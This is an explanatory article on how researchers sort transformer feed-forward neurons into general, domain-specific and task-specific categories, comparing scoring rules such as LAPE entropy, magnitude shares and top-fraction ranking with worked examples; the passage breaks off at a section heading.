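# General, domain-specific and task-specific neurons in transformer feed-forward layers

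## Feed-forward neurons and the three categories

Most large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then the feed-forward part processes each token separately. The feed-forward part contains units called neurons. Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023, has 458,752 of them. General neurons are active on almost any text, domain-specific neurons mainly on one kind of text, such as Chinese or program code, and task-specific neurons mainly during one task, such as translation or question answering. Researchers sort neurons this way partly to learn how a model's functions are divided among its neurons, and partly for practical purposes, such as fitting a model onto a small device or retraining one ability without damaging the rest.

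### Inside the feed-forward layer

The model holds a vector for each token, called the residual stream, which has 4,096 numbers in Mistral 7B. In each layer, the attention and feed-forward parts each compute a vector of the same length and add it to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token.

For each neuron, the layer multiplies each number in the incoming vector by the neuron's corresponding input weight and adds up the products. The sum is large when the vector points the same way as the weights and negative when it points the opposite way. A non-linear function turns the sum into the neuron's activation, which scales the neuron's output vector. The layer adds the scaled vector to the residual stream.

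In a toy model with vectors of three numbers, suppose the token's vector is (1, 2, −1) and the neuron's input weights are (0.5, 1, 1). The weighted sum is then 0.5 + 2 − 1 = 1.5. The classic non-linear function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the activation is 1.5. If the neuron's output vector is (0, 2, −1), the neuron adds 1.5 times that vector, or (0, 3, −1.5), to the stream. If the sum had been −1.5, the activation would have been zero and the neuron would have added nothing.

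For the whole layer, with *m* neurons, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the computation in a form equivalent to this:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = g(xW_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\, w^{\text{out}}_i, \qquad a_i = g(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_i)$$

Here *x* is the incoming vector, *g* is the non-linear function, *a*ᵢ is the activation of neuron *i*, and the two *w* vectors are that neuron's input weights and output vector. The right-hand side splits the layer's output into one term per neuron, which makes it possible to remove a neuron without changing the others in the layer.

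The non-linear function is also a reason to study individual neurons. Ferrando and colleagues explain that without it, one could rotate the hidden numbers by any amount, undo the rotation in the output matrix, and get exactly the same outputs from entirely different "neurons". A function that acts on each hidden number separately prevents this, which makes single neurons more likely to mean something on their own, but doesn't guarantee it.

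### The gated layer of current models

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested layers in which each neuron has two sets of input weights and multiplies the two results together. The variant that caught on is SwiGLU:

$$a_i = \mathrm{Swish}(x \cdot w^{\text{gate}}_i)\,\times\,(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_i), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

As before, *a*ᵢ scales an output vector and the layer sums the results. Swish (SiLU in some papers) resembles ReLU for large inputs but dips slightly below zero for negative ones. Since the gate needs a third weight matrix, Shazeer cut the hidden layer from 3,072 units to 2,048 to keep the parameter count and computation equal. SwiGLU reached a log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 1.636 on unseen text, against 1.677 for ReLU. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement and credited "divine benevolence".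 *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that have since adopted SwiGLU as a standard component.

The change from ReLU to gated activations matters for sorting neurons. A ReLU activation is zero or positive. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out that a gated activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the same neuron can add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another. The paper also notes that flipping the signs of both the input weights and the output vector reverses the sign of the neuron's activation but leaves its behavior unchanged. Taken alone, the sign of a gated neuron's activation is therefore an accident of how training set the signs of its weights.

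A gated neuron's activation can also be measured in more places. Suppose the gate's weighted sum is 1.5 and the other branch gives −2. Swish turns 1.5 into about 1.23, so the product is about −2.45. A researcher who counts any value above zero as active will call this neuron active when measuring the gate, but inactive when measuring the product. A researcher who uses the product's absolute value will rank it among the stronger neurons of the layer.

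Published studies differ on which value they treat as a neuron's activation. Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026), in *SelectInfer*, record the absolute value of the product as it enters the output matrix. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) defines a neuron as one column of the first matrix followed by the non-linear function, and counts it as active above zero; in a gated layer, the closest match to that definition is the gate branch. *From Neurons to Semantics* (2025) calls the value on the ungated branch the "activation". Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, could have used either branch to estimate each neuron's influence on an answer, and chose the ungated one because it gave better results in their tests. The product is the best candidate for the name "activation" because it scales the output vector.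 The other values can still be useful signals, but two studies that use different values may reach different conclusions about the same neuron without either being wrong.

### How many neurons there are

The number of feed-forward neurons in a model is the number of layers times the hidden size of each feed-forward layer. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) lists 32 layers with a hidden size of 14,336, which gives 458,752 neurons. Llama-2-7B, which Chen and colleagues studied, has 32 layers with a hidden size of 11,008, or 352,256 neurons. Each Mistral neuron has 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights, so together the neurons hold about 5.6 billion of the model's roughly 7 billion parameters.

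Some papers also count neurons in the attention layers. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, define a neuron as any single row or column of a parameter matrix, including attention matrices. *NEAT* (2025) counts "attention neurons" as well as feed-forward ones. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, count channels in both attention and feed-forward matrices, taking their values before any non-linear function, and get 1,245,184 neurons for Llama 3.1-8B.

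The way channels are counted can explain the gap between that total and Mistral's 458,752. A model with Mistral 7B's dimensions has exactly 1,245,184 such channels if each feed-forward unit counts twice (once for its input weights and once for its output vector) and the attention matrices add 10,240 per layer. Counting a unit twice makes little functional sense, because Zhao and colleagues observe that switching off its input side has the same effect as switching off its output side.

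Percentages from different papers therefore have different denominators. Ji and colleagues report 30 crucial neurons in Llama 3.1-8B, or 0.0024% of their total. As a share of the model's 458,752 feed-forward neurons, 30 would be 0.0065%, nearly three times as much. Zhao and colleagues' often-repeated finding that a model loses a language when 0.13% of its neurons are disabled also counts matrix rows and columns as neurons.

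### The three categories

A *general neuron* is strongly or often active across all the domains and tasks that someone measured. A *domain-specific neuron* is active mainly on one kind of text, such as Chinese, program code or medicine. A *task-specific neuron* is active mainly, or influential mainly, when the model does one kind of task, such as classifying the sentiment of a review. (So-called knowledge neurons, tied to a single stated fact, are a finer division again.)

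A text's domain is its subject or language, and the task is what the model must do with the text. For example, a model could be told to translate a French film review or to judge whether the critic liked the film. The text is the same but the task differs, so a neuron specific to French should be active under either instruction. A model could also summarise a medical abstract and a court ruling, which is one task in two domains. A neuron specific to summarisation should be active on both texts.

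To distinguish domain-specific neurons from task-specific ones, an experiment has to vary either the domain or the task and keep the other fixed. Chen and colleagues vary the domain and keep the task roughly fixed by putting high-school questions from six subjects, including biology and geography, into the same multiple-choice format. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) treats programming languages as domains and looks for neurons that favour one of them.

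Kabakibo and colleagues use a less clean set-up. They compare question answering, summarisation and translation, but the questions are about everyday physical common sense, the summaries are of news articles, and the translations are from German. In that initial comparison German occurs only in the translation data, so a neuron that stands out during translation might be specific to the task or just to German. This ambiguity matters a good deal if the result is used as evidence that a neuron is task-specific, though it hardly matters for their purpose, which is to decide what to load onto a device with 8 GB of memory.

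The vocabulary makes the categories harder to separate. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts 46 tasks into four "cognitive domains" (language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning), so a domain there is a family of tasks.

### Categories depend on what was measured

A neuron that is active only on French and Spanish would count as a French neuron in a study of French, English and Chinese, but as a general neuron in a study of just French and Spanish, even though the neuron itself is the same.

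Wang, Haddow and colleagues give the clearest demonstration in *Sharing Matters* (2024). They translated the same inputs into ten languages, ran them through several models, chiefly the multilingual BLOOMZ-7B, and gave each neuron one of four labels. *All-shared* neurons had an activation above zero in every language, *partial-shared* neurons in more than one but not all, *specific* neurons in exactly one, and *non-activated* neurons in none. When they increased the number of languages from three to nine on a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, the proportion of partial-shared neurons rose noticeably.

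Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that more languages encourage more sharing. But the direction of the change follows from the definitions, at least if each larger set of languages contains the smaller one. A neuron that is active in two languages and inactive in a third stays partial-shared however many languages are added, while an all-shared neuron loses its label if it is inactive in any new language. The experiment does show that the effect is large enough to matter, so a count of "general" neurons means little without a list of what was compared.

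The labels also changed from one input to the next. On a task that probes factual knowledge, almost no neuron kept the same label across all examples, and fewer than 10% of the non-activated neurons stayed inactive throughout. Some of this instability comes from the method, which uses only whether the activation at the last token of each input is above zero. Averages over many tokens would be steadier. Still, a category is best taken as a summary of a neuron's behaviour over a body of text, not as a prediction of what it will do on the next sentence.

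### Ablation, overlap and neurons with several meanings

A neuron's activity alone doesn't show that the model needs it. The usual test is *ablation*, which means replacing the neuron's activation with zero, an average, or its value from another input, and measuring how much the model's performance drops. A *matched random control* does the same to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. When Zhao and colleagues switched off the neurons they had identified for a language, Mistral's average score for summarising in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian fell from 25.8 to 0.21, compared with 25.7 when they switched off random neurons.

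The random control rules out that any damage of that size would ruin French. It doesn't show that the neurons are specific to a language, because removing general neurons could ruin French equally. Showing specificity also requires evidence that the model still works in another language. Zhao and colleagues report such a case on a reading-comprehension test, where switching off language-specific neurons in the layers they link to understanding the query left English stable and lowered the other languages by 14%.

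To compare two sets of neurons, such as those for French and those for Spanish, researchers often use the *Jaccard overlap*, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. It ranges from 0 to 1, and the overlap expected by chance grows with the size of the sets. Two random selections of neurons from the same layer overlap at about 0.25 if each contains 40% of the layer, and at about 0.005 if each contains 1%.

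A *polysemantic* neuron responds to several unrelated things, so it is hard to classify under a single label. One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by encoding features in combinations of neurons. Another complication, reported in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026), is that the same neuron can help a model with one task and harm it on another.

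### Rival names

Nearly every paper has its own terms for these categories, and some are misleading. Kabakibo and colleagues' terms are the most misleading. They call task-specific neurons "base" neurons and general neurons "secondary" or "model-specific", where "model-specific" means characteristic of the model whatever the task.

| Term | Where it occurs | Nearest category | What to watch for |
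|---|---|---|---|
| base, static | Kabakibo and colleagues | task-specific | "base" suggests the opposite |
| secondary, model-specific | Kabakibo and colleagues | general | "specific" refers to the model |
| keystone, backbone | Ji and colleagues | general | removal must also make the model collapse; attention channels count |
| all-shared | Wang and colleagues | general | shared across languages, for one input |
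| common | Chen and colleagues | general | case studies link them to option letters and words like "and" |
| common | *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* | general | shared by the neuron sets of four tasks |
| language-specific | *Language-Specific Neurons*; Zhao and colleagues | domain-specific | the two count neurons differently |

The rows marked "general" describe related kinds of neuron, but not necessarily the same kind. For example, a neuron that promotes the letter "B" in multiple-choice answers and a neuron whose removal breaks the whole model may both be active across all domains and tasks, but there's no reason to expect them to be the same neuron.

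### Early work

The practice of asking what activates a given transformer neuron goes back largely to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, by Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020). They proposed that a neuron's input weights work as a key, which matches a pattern in the text, and its output vector as a value, which raises the probability of the tokens likely to come next. Their model was small by today's standards, with 16 layers and 65,536 neurons. They sampled 160 neurons, retrieved the 25 text beginnings that activated each one most, and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns.

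The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow, such as a shared last word. In layers 10 to 16 more of them concerned meaning, and one neuron in the top layer was close to domain-specific, responding to passages about television shows. But each neuron had only one annotator, who saw only its top 25 examples, so the results provide little evidence about the weaker activations that make up most of a neuron's activity. The same experiments also showed that neurons rarely act alone. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it.

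The key-value reading became standard. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still starts from it and compares it with sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that represent a layer's activity as a larger set of rarely active features.

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied the OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, and recorded only whether each neuron was active. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons were "dead", meaning they never activated on over 20 million tokens of varied text. All the dead neurons were in the first half of the network. Other neurons were token detectors, active only for one small group of tokens, such as the various spellings of "weather". The largest model had 5,351 of them, and for over 80% of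 token detectors the output vector pointed away from the token that had triggered them. The activation of positional neurons depended on a token's position in the text and little or not at all on which token it was. Voita and colleagues took these neurons as evidence against a purely key-value account, in which every key should match some pattern in the text.

These types do not correspond to the three categories. A positional neuron that behaves the same way on encyclopedia articles and on code will look general, although it has nothing to do with any ability that both kinds of text require. A neuron that detects the word "he" will look general in a comparison of English texts but domain-specific once Chinese texts are included.

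The OPT study could also define "active" more simply than later studies could. OPT uses ReLU, which outputs exact zeros, so the study could count any neuron with a nonzero output as active. Swish outputs zero only when its input is exactly zero, so practically every neuron in a SwiGLU model has some activation on every token, and researchers have to decide how much activation counts as active.

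## Scoring neurons by when they are active

The simplest way to sort neurons is to run the model on text from several domains and record each neuron's activations. This takes only forward passes, so a researcher can score every neuron at once. The full record is too big to analyze directly, since running 100 million tokens through Mistral 7B would produce about 46 trillion activations. Researchers therefore reduce it to one number for each neuron in each domain, such as the share of tokens on which the neuron was active. A selectivity score then measures how much a neuron's numbers differ between domains.

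Every step involves a choice. Some of the choices look like housekeeping, but they can change the result as much as the formula does.

### Choosing the text

Tang and colleagues introduced the best-known scoring rule in *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024), using 100 million tokens of Wikipedia for each language. In *Language Arithmetics* (2025), Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues applied the same rule to 21 languages, using 500 MB of cleaned web text and Wikipedia for each. Ji and colleagues used only four prompts, covering general knowledge, mathematics, code and multilingual ability. When they repeated the search with five groups of entirely different prompts, the sets of neurons they selected overlapped by 80% to 95% on average in most models.

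Ji and colleagues needed only four prompts because they were looking for neurons that are strongly active nearly all the time. Four prompts would be too few to find a neuron that is active on one token in 250. With 100 million tokens, chance variation hardly matters, and the main concern is whether the text represents the domain.

*Decodable but Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) compares English, code, Spanish and Chinese, using Wikipedia articles for English, short Python exercises for code, and a collection of translated sentences for Spanish and Chinese. A neuron that is more active on encyclopedia prose could therefore look like an English neuron. Using Wikipedia for every language only partly solves this problem, because Wikipedias in different languages cover different topics. Translating the same passages into each language, as Wang and colleagues did, keeps the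 topic constant, but it means studying translated text.

Testing selected neurons on the same data used to select them is also risky, because with hundreds of thousands of neurons, some will look selective on any one sample by luck. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of emotion-related neurons in a model that handles both images and text, guards against this by computing its scores on one part of the data and checking the selected neurons on another.

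### Choosing the tokens

A researcher can record a neuron's activation at every token or only at the last one. The model begins its answer at the last token, so activations there reflect the coming answer as well as the text so far. In a pilot experiment on school and university subjects, Armstrong and colleagues gave the model full multiple-choice questions and found that its internal states at the last token clustered by the letter it was about to choose, not by subject. A search for biology neurons in that data might have found neurons for an answer letter instead.

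They solved the problem by giving the model the question without the answer choices and averaging over all the question's tokens. That suits a study of domains, but a study of tasks needs to include the instruction, because the instruction distinguishes translating a review from judging its sentiment.

Researchers can also choose whether to record activations while the model reads text or while it generates text. Most of the studies here feed in existing text, but Ji and colleagues let the model answer each prompt and average over the tokens it generates. This captures the neurons that are active while the model performs a task, but it also makes the corpus depend partly on the model. Tang and colleagues note that LLaMA-2 tends to answer Chinese questions in English, so activations recorded during those answers could come largely from English text.

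### What "above zero" means

Many rules count a neuron as active whenever its value is above zero. With ReLU this is exact, because inactive neurons output zero.

In a gated layer, Tang and colleagues apply the test to the output of the gate branch, which is positive exactly when the gate's weighted sum is positive. The test therefore picks out the same tokens that ReLU would. For the remaining tokens, where ReLU would give zero, Swish gives small negative values, down to about −0.28, and the layer multiplies them by the output of the ungated branch, which can be large. If the gate gives −0.28 and the ungated branch gives 10, the activation is −2.8. The neuron counts as inactive even though it contributes more than a neuron whose gate gives 1.2 and whose ungated branch gives 1.

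Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, measured how much models rely on neurons that the above-zero test counts as inactive. They replaced only negative gate sums with zero, which silences a neuron whenever the test counts it as inactive. They did this to the neurons whose weighted sums had distributions furthest from a bell curve. Treating 2% of the neurons doubled perplexity in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and treating 5% did so in Qwen3 8B. The same change to random neurons did far less damage. Treating 1% of the neurons also sharply reduced the models' ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

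These were unusual neurons, chosen for their distributions, and most neurons probably lose much less when their negative values are removed. But the experiment shows that a negative value does not always mean a neuron is off in these models.

Counting positive values of the product, rather than of the gate, causes a worse problem because of the sign symmetry that Gerstner and Schütze pointed out. Suppose a neuron has a positive product on 40% of English tokens and 1% of others. If the signs of its ungated input weights and output vector were reversed, the model would give exactly the same outputs, but the neuron would have a positive product on 60% of English tokens and 99% of others (ignoring exact zeros). It would then look like a general neuron instead of an English one. Counting positive gate values avoids this problem because Swish treats positive and negative inputs differently.

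Recording the absolute value of the product avoids the difficulty with signs, but the size of an activation is also partly arbitrary. If the ungated input weights were twice as large and the output vector half as long, the recorded activation would double, but the neuron would add the same vector to the stream. It's therefore reasonable to compare one neuron's magnitude on English with its magnitude on code, but riskier to compare the magnitudes of two different neurons without accounting for the lengths of their output vectors.

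Taking absolute values also discards the sign of the activation. A gated neuron that adds its output vector on French text and subtracts it equally strongly on Chinese text has the same average magnitude on both, so it looks general.

### Four example neurons

To compare the scoring rules, suppose a researcher has recorded four neurons, A, B, C and D, on English, code, Spanish and Chinese. A, B and C have a magnitude of 1 when active and 0 otherwise, so their mean magnitude equals their activation probability. D is active equally often in every domain but much more strongly on code.

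| Neuron | Tokens on which it is active | Mean magnitude over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% in every domain | 0.5 in every domain |
| B | 40% in English, 1% in each other domain | 0.4 in English, 0.01 in each other domain |
| C | 0.4% in English, none elsewhere | 0.004 in English, 0 elsewhere |
| D | 30% in every domain | 2.0 on code, 0.2 in each other domain |

Most people would call A general, B an English neuron, and C too inactive to matter much. D is harder to classify because the answer depends on whether "active mainly on code" refers to how often the neuron is active or how strongly.

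### Activation-probability entropy

By early 2024 researchers had linked individual neurons to facts, word positions and points of grammar, but many of their methods were too expensive to run on every neuron of a large model. Tang and colleagues proposed counting activations instead. Their rule, *language activation probability entropy* or LAPE, has three steps:

$$p_k = \text{share of tokens in language } k \text{ with gate output above } 0$$

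$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad \mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k$$

The middle step divides a neuron's probabilities so that they add up to 1. The last step computes their entropy, which is zero when all the activity is in one language and highest when the activity is equal in all languages. With four domains, the maximum is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms).

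For neuron B, the probabilities are 0.40, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.43. Dividing each by 0.43 gives about 0.93 for English and 0.023 for each of the others. English contributes 0.07 to the entropy and the other three together contribute 0.26, for a total of about 0.33. A and D score the maximum of 1.39 because each is active equally often everywhere. C scores zero, the most selective score possible, even though it is almost never active.

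Tang and colleagues therefore set a minimum activation probability at the 95th percentile of the values pooled from all neurons in all languages, which was 0.515 for LLaMA-2-70B. Among the neurons that exceeded this minimum in at least one language, they kept those with the lowest entropy, up to 1% of all neurons in the model. They then assigned each selected neuron to every language in which it exceeded the minimum.

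The floor removes neurons like C, but in LLaMA-2-70B it would also remove B, which is active on only 40% of English tokens, even though it is forty times as active in English as in anything else. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* reports higher floors, 0.531 for CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B. So LAPE, with its usual settings, finds neurons that are active on more than half of a language's tokens. It would exclude a neuron that responds only to certain Spanish verb endings, even if that neuron were never active in another language.

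The quota has a different drawback. It selects the same number of neurons however specialised the model is. LLaMA-2-70B has about 2.29 million feed-forward neurons, and LAPE selected about 23,000 of them, as a 1% quota requires. With seven languages, between 5% and 35% of all neurons pass the floor, depending on how often the same neuron passes in several languages. The final selection is therefore between about 3% and 20% of the neurons that pass the floor. These have the most uneven activity of that group, but the rule doesn't guarantee that their activity is very uneven.

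*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a neuron can count as specific to several languages at once if its entropy is low enough. In Tang and colleagues' paper, the neuron counts for the seven languages add up to about 34,500, so the average selected neuron belongs to 1.5 languages. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons are the same.

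English has only 836 neurons in that count, while each of the other languages has roughly 5,000 to 6,000. Tang and colleagues suggest that English, as the dominant language of the training data, needs fewer dedicated neurons. However, the count doesn't measure how many neurons the model uses for English, because a neuron that is equally active in all seven languages has maximum entropy and is excluded. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* selects the same number of neurons, about 400, for each language to avoid comparing groups of such different sizes. The paper also calls LAPE "highly dependent on hyperparameter thresholds".

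### What LAPE found in language models

To test the selection, Tang and colleagues set the chosen neurons to zero in LLaMA-2-70B and had GPT-4 grade the model's answers from 1 to 10. Zeroing the neurons chosen for Chinese lowered the average grade for Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46, while zeroing random neurons lowered it only to 4.18.

The effects were less specific among related languages. Switching off the Spanish neurons lowered the Spanish score from 3.51 to 2.01, but it also lowered the French score from 4.19 to 2.57, nearly as far as switching off the French neurons did. The Chinese score fell much less, to 3.51. Some of the "Spanish" neurons may be better described as Romance-language neurons, or Spanish and French may depend on one another in some other way.

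Tang and colleagues also did the reverse, raising the activations of a language's neurons to their average for that language, to stop the model from replying in the wrong language. The share of answers in the right language rose from 40% to 99% for Indonesian and from 87% to 99% for Chinese. This is evidence that the neurons influence which language the model replies in, but weaker evidence that they hold the model's knowledge of that language.

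They compared LAPE with simpler alternatives on the smaller LLaMA-2-7B. One selected neurons that were active on more than 95% of a language's tokens. This rule does not compare languages, so a neuron that is always active counts for all of them, and the rule produced no clear language-specific pattern. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) uses a similar baseline, which selects any neuron whose activation stays above zero throughout every sentence in a language, and also gets large sets that overlap between languages.

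LAPE's results on LLaMA-2-7B looked much more selective, but when Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, masked the neurons LAPE identifies in that model, they saw almost no loss in the target language on tests of knowledge and reading.

### Adapting the entropy rule

The formula isn't specific to languages, so researchers have applied it to other categories. The programming study above uses eleven programming languages and English, and *MMNeuron* (Huo, Yan and colleagues, 2024) uses kinds of image, such as medical scans and satellite photographs. Researchers also still use the original version, for example in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026).

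*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono, 2026) scores the 36,864 feed-forward neurons of a transformer trained to fill in missing parts of audio recordings. The categories include environmental sounds, spoken languages, emotions, musical genres and octaves. The paper uses LAPE's entropy formula, but defines activation probability as the share of recordings in a class, rather than tokens, for which the neuron has a positive activation.

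They describe their selection steps as following LAPE, but these also differ from Tang and colleagues'. They first remove only the least active 5% of neurons, a much weaker condition than a floor at the 95th percentile. They then keep the 1% with the lowest entropy, or 2% for two datasets with about fifty classes each. From these they choose the top 5% by activation probability for the class. A moderately active neuron like B could therefore pass the first step and be ranked by entropy, which it couldn't under the original floor in LLaMA-2-70B.

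The procedure found an average of 102 neurons per class. In a model with the same architecture trained on labelled sounds, it found an average of 55, and for one dataset of speakers from different countries it found none for about half the classes. Kawamura and colleagues take this as a sign that learning without labels produces neurons for categories the model was never trained to identify.

Kawamura and colleagues tested two sets of neurons by ablation. Switching off 22 neurons shared by anger and happiness reduced the model's accuracy on those two emotions, while switching off 22 random neurons had smaller and more scattered effects. Switching off 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz reportedly improved recognition of country and pop. The researchers attribute this to the model relying less on neurons that had led to errors. The neurons affected classification in both tests, but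 only the emotion test showed lower accuracy on the classes used to select them.

Raw entropy scores aren't comparable between studies that use different numbers of domains, because the maximum score rises with the number of domains. It is 1.39 nats for four domains, 1.95 for seven and 3.91 for fifty. A neuron that is equally active in two domains and inactive in the rest always scores 0.69 nats, which is half the maximum for four domains but less than a fifth of the maximum for fifty.

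Entropy is also poor at finding neurons that are inactive in just one domain. A neuron active on 60% of tokens in English, code and Spanish but never in Chinese scores 1.10 nats, close to the four-domain maximum, so LAPE would be unlikely to select it. Such a neuron may still be worth including in a set of language-related neurons, because it is consistently inactive on Chinese.

### A domain's share of mean magnitude

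Armstrong and colleagues use a score that measures how strongly a neuron is active instead of how often. They record the absolute value of the product as it enters the output matrix and average it over all tokens of a domain. (They call this value a "pre-activation", because it comes before the output matrix, but it has already passed through the non-linear function.) If $M_d$ is a neuron's mean magnitude on domain $d$ and there are $K$ domains, the domain's share is:

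$$\sigma_d = \frac{M_d}{M_1 + M_2 + \cdots + M_K}$$

The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A neuron with no preference has a share of 1/*K* in every domain, and a neuron active in only one domain has a share of almost 1 there.

For neuron D, the share for code is 2.0 / (2.0 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2), or 0.77. Armstrong and colleagues treat anything above 0.60 as a strong preference, so D is a code neuron under this rule, whereas the entropy rule gave it the same score as the general neuron A. The rules disagree because the entropy rule uses only how often a neuron is active, while the share also depends on how strongly it is active. D is active on 30% of tokens in every domain, but if inactive tokens count as zero in the averages, its mean strength when active is about 6.7 on code and 0.67 elsewhere.

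The two rules give the same result for A, which has a share of 0.25 in each domain, and for B, which has a share of 0.93 for English. Both also misclassify C, whose share for English is nearly 1. A share is a ratio, so like entropy it doesn't measure overall activity and needs a floor. But the arbitrary scale of each neuron's activations doesn't affect the score, since doubling all of a neuron's magnitudes leaves its shares unchanged.

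Averaging also hides how often a neuron is active. D's mean of 2.0 on code could come from moderate activity on many tokens or from a magnitude of 200 on 1% of them. In the second case, D might respond to a single rare symbol and have little to do with code in general. Activation probability would distinguish the two cases.

Tang and colleagues tried a magnitude-based version of their rule, replacing each activation probability with the neuron's mean activation. Switching off the neurons this version selected for one language interfered with other languages more than under LAPE. For example, switching off its Indonesian neurons also harmed Spanish. This is at most weak evidence against the share rule, because Armstrong and colleagues average absolute values, while a plain mean lets positive and negative values cancel. They also measure the product, whereas Tang and colleagues' definition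 of a neuron uses the gate.

Before selecting neurons for a domain, Armstrong and colleagues exclude the 0.1% with the highest mean magnitude across all domains, about 459 neurons in Mistral 7B. These neurons are strongly active on everything, and removing them from the model damages performance in every domain, so including even a few in a "Spanish" set would make the set look more important for Spanish than it is. They then rank the remaining neurons by how far each neuron's share exceeds 1/*K*.

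### Ranking by top fraction

A third approach is to rank neurons by activity within each domain, keep a fixed top fraction, and compare the resulting sets. Neurons that appear in every set are candidates for general neurons, and those that appear in only one are candidates for domain-specific neurons.

Ji and colleagues use the method to look for general neurons. For each prompt, they average the absolute activation of every neuron (a term they also apply to attention channels) over the generated tokens. They then rank the neurons within each weight matrix of each layer and select those in the top fraction for all four prompts. Ranking within a matrix stops layers with generally large activations from filling the list. The selected neurons are only candidates. To find the crucial ones, they switch off more and more of the highest-ranked candidates until the model fails.

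Applied to the four example neurons, with two kept per domain, the ranking by mean magnitude gives these results:

| Neuron | Entropy (nats) | Largest share | In the top two for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.39 | 0.25 | all four domains |
| B | 0.33 | 0.93 (English) | English |
| C | 0 | nearly 1 (English) | none |
| D | 1.39 | 0.77 (code) | code, Spanish, Chinese |

The ranking excludes C without a separate floor, because a nearly inactive neuron never ranks near the top. But it makes D look like a neuron for everything except English. D is no less active on English than on Spanish or Chinese, and it misses the English list only because B, which has little activity elsewhere, ranks above it there.

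If we keep one neuron per domain instead of two, the model appears to have no general neurons. A ranks first in English, Spanish and Chinese, but D ranks above it on code, so no neuron is in all four sets. Real layers have thousands of neurons, so a single higher-ranked neuron matters less, but it can still push a neuron near the cutoff off the list. Whether a neuron is selected therefore depends on the other neurons' activity as well as its own.

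Top-fraction ranking also compares magnitudes between neurons, so the arbitrary scale of activations affects it but not entropy or shares. A neuron with small activations and a long output vector may contribute a great deal and still rank low.

The method is better at comparing whole domains than at labelling single neurons. *RACE* (2026) ranks neurons within each layer by its own score and compares the neurons selected for three domains. When the top 1% were selected for each domain, 8.5% of the feed-forward neurons selected for at least one domain were selected for all three. With the top 10%, the overlap was 13.7%. Random selection would give about 0.003% and 0.4%, so the domains do share neurons, but the amount of overlap depends on how many neurons are selected.

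### Combining several scores

None of these rules considers how much a neuron's activation varies from one example to the next. *FearCaut-Qwen* includes a score that does, the standardised mean difference, also known as Cohen's *d*. It is the neuron's mean on the target category minus its mean on a reference category, divided by their pooled standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{reference}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

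In the four-neuron example, comparing English with Spanish token by token gives *d* ≈ 1.10 for B but only 0.09 for C. C scores low because its average activity is small compared with its variation, even though both entropy and shares rank it above B. A disadvantage of *d* is that it compares only two categories at a time, so a high score for English against Spanish could mean that the neuron is especially active on English, or just that it is unusually inactive on Spanish.

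*FearCaut-Qwen* uses this score alongside three others. One measures how far the neuron's mean for an emotion departs from its mean over the whole dataset. Another counts how often the neuron is in the top 1% of its layer for that emotion, and subtracts the average for the control categories. The third is based on entropy and uses the neuron's whole range of responses, not just its mean. The study combines the four rankings, giving a neuron the worst possible rank in any list it is missing from. A neuron therefore can't reach the top through a single extreme score, as C could under entropy alone. But a neuron like D, which is selective in strength but not in frequency, may rank lower even though its preference for code is real.

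## Scoring neurons by their effect on the output

A neuron can be very active on Spanish text without affecting what the model predicts. Activation scores can't detect this, because they use only the neuron's activity and not what the rest of the model does with it. Attribution scores estimate how much each neuron changes the output, and ablation measures that change directly.

### Strong activations with no effect

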